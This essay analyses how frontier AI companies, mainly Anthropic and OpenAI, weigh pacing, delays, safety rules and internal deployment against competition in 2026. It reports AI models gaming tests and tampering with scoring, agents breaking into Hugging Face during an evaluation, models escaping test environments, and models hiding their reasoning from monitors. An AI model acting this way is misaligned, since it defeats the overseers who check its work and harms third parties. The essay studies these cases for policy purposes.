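Anthropic also announced a delay, on November 30. In an essay, Amodei said that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Some news reports, including *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), described the delay as one to a release rather than to training.

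Johnson quotes Amodei on two other delays. Anthropic had held back the general release of new frontier models because the filters that detect misuse were not yet good enough for those models. It had also limited employees' use of a frontier model while it tested the model further and improved its monitoring.

The six-week training delay was not a response to a safety incident, according to Amodei. If so, it shows that Anthropic will give up some time in a close race, but not how the company behaves when it finds a serious fault. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But in September he had asked for an extra year or two, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year.

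How much business Anthropic loses from the delay depends on whether customers have to wait longer for better models. If Anthropic's products did not improve for six weeks while those of two equal rivals did, the formula from the sales data implies that it would lose a little over a fifth of its market share. But Anthropic has several unreleased models that are stronger than anything it sells. It can release those in the meantime, and might also make up some of the lost weeks later in training.

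Some of Anthropic's other steps are harder to reverse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Moving people can both lengthen the time to danger and shorten the response time, whereas a pause only adds weeks. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help train later ones. Amodei wants the law to make the whole industry wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models.

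### Rules that mention rivals

Companies have also written down what they would do if a competitor were less careful. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It also said it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

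A company can reasonably argue for releasing a dangerous capability that criminals can already buy elsewhere, because withholding it would prevent little harm and lose customers. But every developer can use the same argument in turn, so the least careful one ends up setting the standard for all. A second supplier also adds some risk, since it may have different weaknesses and reach different people.

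Critics can fairly cite the clause as written evidence that competition can speed up AI development, but OpenAI didn't rely on it for Astra. It justified that release with its ordinary test, that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change.

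From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception. The company could relax its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. The policy's main rule was stricter and committed Anthropic to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them.

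In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew that commitment. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. According to a Time article that month, Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan told Time that commitments by one company alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

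Anthropic's February revision is the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety commitment and giving competition as the reason. But the revision changed what Anthropic promises, and in November the company delayed a training run though no rule required it to. A voluntary delay is less useful to others than a promise, because competitors can't rely on it when deciding whether to slow down themselves.

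### What Anthropic tells its investors

A company that sells shares to the public might find it harder to put safety before revenue. Anthropic tells investors at the front of its S-1 that it is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors therefore have legal room to hold back a profitable model, but this duty doesn't specify when they should.

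Outside shareholders also have little power to force a launch. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, and the co-founders' company controls 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters. Investors can still sell their shares, which would matter to a company that expects to need large sums for compute.

In a later amendment, on November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Amodei announced the training delay twenty days later but attributed it to a higher standard of alignment and security, so meeting the threshold may not have caused the delay.

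### Days where there had been months

In April 2025, the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, down from several months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. Some testers of o3, which was then unreleased, reportedly had less than a week. OpenAI had spent six months on safety work before it launched GPT-4, and one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

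OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, answered that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and that it needed less time because it had automated much of its testing. This is a fair point, because the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of how much testing gets done. A thousand automated conversations in an afternoon may find more problems than one person does in a month. But automated tests are less likely to find a problem that nobody has thought to test for, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI missed that same month.

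METR had about three weeks to test o3 before its launch, which METR called a relatively short time. It found that the model tried to cheat in 1 to 2 percent of attempts at its tasks, for example by tampering with how a task was scored. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025.

Fifteen months later, agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and METR found in an August 2026 investigation that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The tendency to seek high scores by improper means was known in April 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 and several successors before anyone had a reliable remedy. These agents were different models in a different setting, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI ignored a specific warning. It still fits the fifth link better than any of the sudden incidents do. For this fault, R is more than fifteen months, while T turned out to be fifteen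 months or less.

Competition may not be why the problem remained unsolved after fifteen months. Nobody knew how to solve it, so researchers might not have done so in that time under any release schedule. A slower schedule would have given them more time before the more capable models arrived, but it might also have given them fewer examples of the fault to study.

The companies have since given some outside testers better access. Johnson reports that Anthropic now has evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture inside the company, with access to its models similar to an employee's. Such evaluators can start work before a launch date is set, so their findings depend less on how many days the developer allows for testing just before release.

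### What insiders say

Several safety researchers left the leading companies in 2026. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February, he wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

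On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak, who said that talking to METR was part of the job, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communication. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a justified concern.

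These people know things that outsiders don't, and some had seen how their companies weighed safety against other aims. Most of those who resigned gave up well-paid work to speak out. OpenAI and Anthropic also have obvious reasons to deny that commercial pressure affects safety. But most of the public testimony is about culture and priorities. It would be much stronger evidence for the objection if it described a manager who, because of a competitor, refused to delay a particular launch to finish correcting a known fault. Satisfied employees also have less reason to speak publicly, so the resignations don't show how common these worries are.

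The dismissals may matter more for their effect on later warnings. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If employees become reluctant to speak to outside evaluators, a warning will take longer to reach anyone who can act on it, even if the release schedule stays the same.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, has since given talks to employees of AI companies. Kokotajlo told Mills that these employees continually discuss whether they should stop, and are conflicted about it. Kokotajlo thinks that top companies should not use their huge computing power to improve models at all, and by that standard a pause of a few weeks is not enough.

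### Whether fixing pays

Customers push developers to fix some faults quickly. In August and early September 2025, three technical bugs made Claude's answers worse, and programmers complained. In the worst hour, one bug sent about 16 percent of requests for one model to servers set up for a different kind of task. Anthropic fixed the bugs over several weeks and published a detailed explanation. It had a commercial reason to do so, because its customers could see the damage and had other models to choose from.

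The reward for fixing a fault is much weaker when customers like the fault, as with flattery, or when it mainly hurts other people. A customer who asks an agent to finish a task may never learn that it broke into someone else's computer to do it. Safeguards can even make a product worse for paying customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking.

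Customers don't seem to have punished OpenAI for delaying Astra. Siddiqui reports that demand was so high when the model went on sale that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, to save computing capacity for existing ones. The demand is evidence that releasing models brings in revenue, but also that a few weeks' delay needn't cost much, since a company that can't serve everyone who wants its product loses fewer sales by launching late.

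Anthropic's delay did not put investors off either. Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially since rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some investors may have read the delay as a sign of how powerful the next model would be. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders will punish any delay.

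Responsible practices may also help a company recruit. Amodei says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and describes asking them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, Amodei says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has an interest in this account, and it fits practices that require little sacrifice better than those that require a lot. A rival can copy a testing procedure to attract a good researcher, but is less likely to stop a training run for the same reason.

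Companies may also have other motives for slowing down. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) lists cynics' suspicions that developers wanted to keep out newcomers, wanted to control their spending before going public, or had run out of computing capacity. Safety is the most likely reason for OpenAI's pauses, because they closely followed specific incidents. But when Altman told staff and reporters in September that moving effort to safety would be worth it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026), OpenAI also had too few chips to serve all its customers. A company gives up less by slowing down during a chip shortage, and it may speed up again once chips are plentiful.

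### Cheap corrections and costly ones

In the cases above, how fast developers responded depended mostly on what the response cost them. OpenAI took four days to withdraw an update that it could replace with the previous version. Safeguards for a single product, like those on Claude Fable 5 and Astra, took one or two months and delayed some sales. Changes to the pace of development lasted two to about six weeks, and in each case the company set its own conditions for starting again.

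A quick withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if the correction took a year. Suppose a company finds a fault in a finished model that its researchers need twelve months to understand. By the sales formula, a developer that stopped releasing for that long would keep only about 13 percent of its market share. No company has yet accepted a loss close to that size in response to a warning, but none has publicly faced such a stark choice, because each has so far found a partial correction, such as a filter or a monitor, that it considered sufficient for the next release.

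Partial corrections are often the right decision. If monitoring catches nearly all attempts at unauthorised access, waiting a year for a model that never makes any could do more harm than good. But a partial correction leaves the underlying fault in place, and the next model may be better at avoiding the monitor. Commercial pressure is most likely to matter when a developer decides whether a partial correction is enough, because that decision is a matter of judgement and outsiders can rarely check it.

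### Cases that never become public

The public record omits both good and bad behaviour, including faults that a company quietly fixes before launch and known faults that it launches with and nobody else notices. If a developer finds twenty faults before launch and fixes sixteen, and users later discover two of the remaining four, outsiders would know about only those two. They might conclude that the developer never fixes anything in time.

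According to Amodei's November essay, Anthropic had already held back general releases and limited the internal use of a model. Someone counting pauses from company announcements could easily have missed both. OpenAI's agents misbehaved on government websites during the summer, but the company didn't tell the public until September 25. The dates in the table are often those on which a company chose to disclose something, so measuring a response from them makes it look faster than it was.

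Companies also have more reason to publicise a pause than a decision to go ahead. They can describe a technical delay as caution, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic account for every case in the table partly because they publish the most about their decisions. Johnson notes that Google and Meta also reported model escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026. A table of public pauses can't show whether those two companies fixed the problem without stopping or carried on without fixing it.

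## Whether keeping models unreleased slows development

A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it to build the next one. If this internal use now determines how fast AI develops, keeping models private would deprive the public of the warnings that releases provide without slowing development. The best evidence on whether it does comes from inside Anthropic.

### What METR found at Anthropic

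METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined private data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

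METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On those figures, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without that help. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This is evidence against the simplest version of the funding channel, in which sales speed up progress by paying for ever larger training runs. But training compute was already growing quickly, and sales may have helped to keep it growing.

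The acceleration is hard to see in released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models rule out that argument. Anthropic made much of its recent progress in models that customers couldn't yet buy, so sales of those models can't have caused that progress, though sales of earlier models may have contributed.

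Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

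### Research without customers

A model can speed up research by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results, none of which requires a sale. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help researchers must be getting. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

Suppose that better methods and larger training runs each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while training runs still contribute one, researchers have to find better methods three times as fast. In Cotra's simple formula, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of research labour and with the square root of the compute used to test ideas. Tripling the pace with the same compute therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times, partly because good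 ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

By the same formula, if lost customer revenue forced Anthropic to halve its experiment compute, better methods would contribute about 2.1 units of progress a year instead of 3. Total progress would fall from 4 units a year to 3.1, which is still more than one and a half times the pace of 2024 and 2025.

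Using AI models as researchers costs little compared with running the experiments. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a research run at Anthropic in which a model produced 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 36 hours, worth roughly $1,250 at the highest public list prices. At that rate, keeping a thousand such runs going all year would cost about $300 million, whereas Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter.

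Companies still need money for compute, and by 2026 Anthropic's customers were covering nearly all of its costs. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes revenue as money for compute that "keeps the flywheel going". He estimates that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. So sales and internal deployment probably both contribute to development, because sales pay for chips and unreleased models help researchers get more out of them. A company that stopped selling would lose part of its funding for chips, but its researchers could still use its unreleased models.

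### A company that planned to sell nothing

Safe Superintelligence comes closest to a test of AI development without sales. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, that it would do nothing else until then, and that its work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They still planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

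Investors funded this approach even though the company had no product and no revenue. Reuters reported that the company raised $1 billion in September 2024, and the Financial Times reported that it raised another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion.

In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that $3 billion went further than it seemed, because companies with products spend much of their money on inference, sales staff and research into product features. But he had also partly reconsidered the plan to go straight to superintelligence. He said the work might take longer than expected, and he now put more weight on letting the world see powerful AI before the final system arrived, because people find it hard to imagine what they haven't seen. He added that any plan would involve some gradual release, and that the open question was what to release first.

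Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars without selling anything. Sutskever, its founder, had strong reasons to avoid the market but still came to see value in incremental release. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was keeping up with the frontier, because by the time of the interview it had released no model for them to test. Few founders have Sutskever's reputation, so others may find it harder to raise as much. Investors also made their offers after ChatGPT had convinced them that AI would be immensely valuable, so other companies' releases may have helped fund Safe Superintelligence.

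Frontier AI development has also become more expensive. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, $3 billion would pay for about four weeks of compute and infrastructure. A company without sales would need far more than that from investors to stay at today's frontier.

### When withheld progress piles up

The overhang argument is that if research continues at the same speed while releases stop, the public model falls further behind the private one. The public then faces all the missing progress at once, either when the developer finally releases a model or when a private model does damage from inside the company.

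Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the capability gap between internal and released models to grow. As progress speeds up, the same delay will leave released models further behind, and the delay itself will probably lengthen. Preparing a model for the public takes filters, interfaces, legal work and extra training in tasks such as designing slides, which distracts a company from building the next model. A company may also expect to earn far more from reaching superintelligence first than from selling its current model, and may fear a public backlash if each launch replaces more workers.

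The gap between a developer's best private model and what the public can use depends on the speed of progress multiplied by the release delay. Suppose the private model improves by 20 points a year on some scale, and the public gets each improvement six months late. The gap is 10 points. If progress doubles in speed and the delay grows to a year, the gap is 40 points.

Critics of release reply that a delay also gives safety researchers and legislators more time. That is true if development slows down, but a company that only stops releasing models may keep developing them just as fast. Even a halt in research can give researchers and legislators less extra time than it seems to if chips accumulate in the meantime.

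Gan's formula for arrival dates can be used to estimate roughly how long a halt in research would delay a takeoff. Suppose all capability research stops for the first 12 months of an 18-month takeoff, while compute keeps doubling every six months. When research restarts, developers have four times as much compute and finish in about 11 months instead of 18. The takeoff ends in month 23, five months later than it would have without the halt. If compute doesn't grow during the halt, the delay is the full 12 months.

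In the first case, safety researchers have 23 months instead of 18, but they spend the first 12 with the older models and have less time with each newer one. Whether this helps depends on what they can learn from the models they already have. Amodei argued in September that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Amodei compared studying them for such behavior to doing psychology on bacteria, but described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If that is right, extra time is worth more now than it was in 2023, even with no new models to study.

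The overhang argument is therefore right when private research continues at nearly full speed, and when people outside the company need to use a model to find its faults or adapt to it. The reply is right when withholding models slows research, chips don't accumulate in the meantime, and researchers and legislators can make progress with the models and evidence they already have. METR's findings suggest that withholding models would slow research only slightly at Anthropic, since AI would keep speeding up research there without new releases.

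### The staff who would not release

The question became urgent on November 24, when Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many people at the two companies no longer believed they could safely release their most capable models. Parekh summarises the technical reasons they gave. Models learn through rewards for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning those rewards by cheating, sometimes by bypassing their own safeguards. The most advanced models also show signs of hiding their reasoning or writing a harmless version of it for whoever is checking.

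Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful models altogether. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

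These accounts are anonymous, and a few dozen people aren't a representative sample of two large companies. But the model faults they describe are as dangerous inside a company as outside it, perhaps more so. A model that cheats on tests and hides its reasoning could do the same while helping to train its successor. Not releasing the model would prevent customers from misusing it but wouldn't prevent this.

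### Making models wait before they build their successors

Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, that would directly restrict internal use by barring developers from using a new frontier model to build its successors. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes his comparison of the wait to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away.

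Anthropic's own 14-day version covers only capability research. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company as saying that during that time it will not apply a frontier-advancing model to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Anthropic can presumably use the model for safety research from the first day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

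Gould and Bostock used a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous AI model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse than the new one.

In the example from the start of this debate about response times, the dangerous model arrives two months before the fix, so a delay of 126 days would be enough but one of 37 days would not. Even this comparison favors the rule, because the delays in the takeoff model accumulate until superintelligence, and a danger that arises earlier would be delayed by less. Both delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that even a year or two is far too little,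 and expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. That would probably require an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter.

On December 2, Patel proposed an amendment that would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until that model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Companies could still take as long as they needed to add safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for its own AI research unless customers also had Fable, the version with safeguards.

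Patel tells the worried staff that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use in building the next model. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping a customer make a weapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents tampering with the training data. Patel therefore criticizes the present practice of withholding such models from the public while using them internally for development.

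The comparison works well for faults in the model itself, such as deception, but less well for misuse. A model that reliably does what its users want, even when a user wants a biological weapon, would be dangerous to sell but fairly safe to give to a few hundred vetted researchers. Patel's rule would stop the company from using it for capability research until it had solved a misuse problem that those researchers don't pose. That would slow development, which Patel would probably welcome, but the reason for the delay would not be that internal use was dangerous.

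### Effects on money, rivals and warnings

Keeping models internal would cut off the revenue from new models, so it is the only one of these options that would reduce funding for development. Under Amodei's wait, a company could still sell a model throughout the 60 or 90 days, and might have more chips to serve customers with. Patel's amendment would increase funding, because a company that wanted to use its best model for research would have to offer it to the public first. For 90 days, the company could use revenue from the model to fund future experiments but could not use the model to help run them. Whether that slows development overall depends on whether the money or the model's help matters more to research, and METR's findings suggest that the model's help now matters a great deal.

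If every company kept its models private, no company could provoke the others with a launch, but they also couldn't see how far their rivals had got. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. A waiting period set by law would hold back all the companies it covered. A company that adopted one alone would lose some of its lead, which may be why Anthropic chose 14 days.

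Under Patel's rule, rivals would see each model before it helped build another, and could train their own models on its answers. Patel considers it a benefit that no company could pull far ahead in secret. But when several companies are close together, the leader can spare less time for corrections.

The waiting periods also begin at different times. Amodei's begins when training ends, so a company can spend the whole period testing the model without losing any further time. Patel's begins at release, so each extra week of testing before release delays when the model can start work on its successor. That would give companies a new reason to rush releases, which is what critics of incremental release complain about. A regulator could reduce the problem by setting minimum safety standards for release, or by counting time spent with outside testers towards the 90 days.

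The clearest advantage of Patel's rule is that millions of people would use a model for three months before it helped build the next one, which would give warning of its problems. Under Amodei's wait, the public would get those warnings only if the company chose to release the model. Otherwise, finding problems would be left to employees and outside evaluators.

But public use can fail to reveal some of the most important faults. Parekh calculates that the 36-hour research run at Anthropic used about ten times as many tokens as a customer on a $200 monthly plan could use in the same time. OpenAI ran more than a thousand agents together before the Hugging Face break-in, which customers rarely do. And if the public version refuses to do frontier AI research, users can't discover how the model behaves when doing it.

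Evaluators inside a company can look for these faults, and METR's assessment gave a serious warning without needing a release, but it was slow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published this on November 5, 113 days later, when even a 90-day wait would have ended. Redactions also limited what governments could learn from the assessment. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena the full version, which would give legislators the evidence without a product launch.

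### Whether pacing protects the leaders

The companies asking for a slower pace are also the ones with the most to lose from cheap competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that large American developers are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models cut into their commercial advantage. Rules could help the leaders because large companies can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones, and because open-weight developers would find it nearly impossible to follow a rule requiring them to control how people use their models. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this.

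The waiting period is a poor way for leading developers to protect their market. It applies to new frontier models, which cheaper rivals mostly aren't building, so it slows the leaders while the others catch up. The sales figures suggest that leading developers would keep losing share to open-weight models during a common halt. A company that only wanted to protect its market would do better to ask for a licence that its smaller rivals couldn't obtain.

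Other parts of Amodei's programme fit the suspicion better. He wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he supports three bills aimed at slowing China down. These measures would serve a commercial motive by hurting Anthropic's cheapest competitors. They would also serve a safety motive by making a slower pace at home easier to sustain, since American companies could delay longer without being overtaken if Chinese companies were further behind.

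Amodei's position on liability is some evidence of good faith. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei opposes using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter rules, and says that complying with regulations should not shield AI companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would probably have asked for both protections. Even a self-interested proposal can reduce risk. Legislators can limit the commercial advantage by applying the wait only above a high level of capability, where few small developers work, and by having outside evaluators decide which models are above it.
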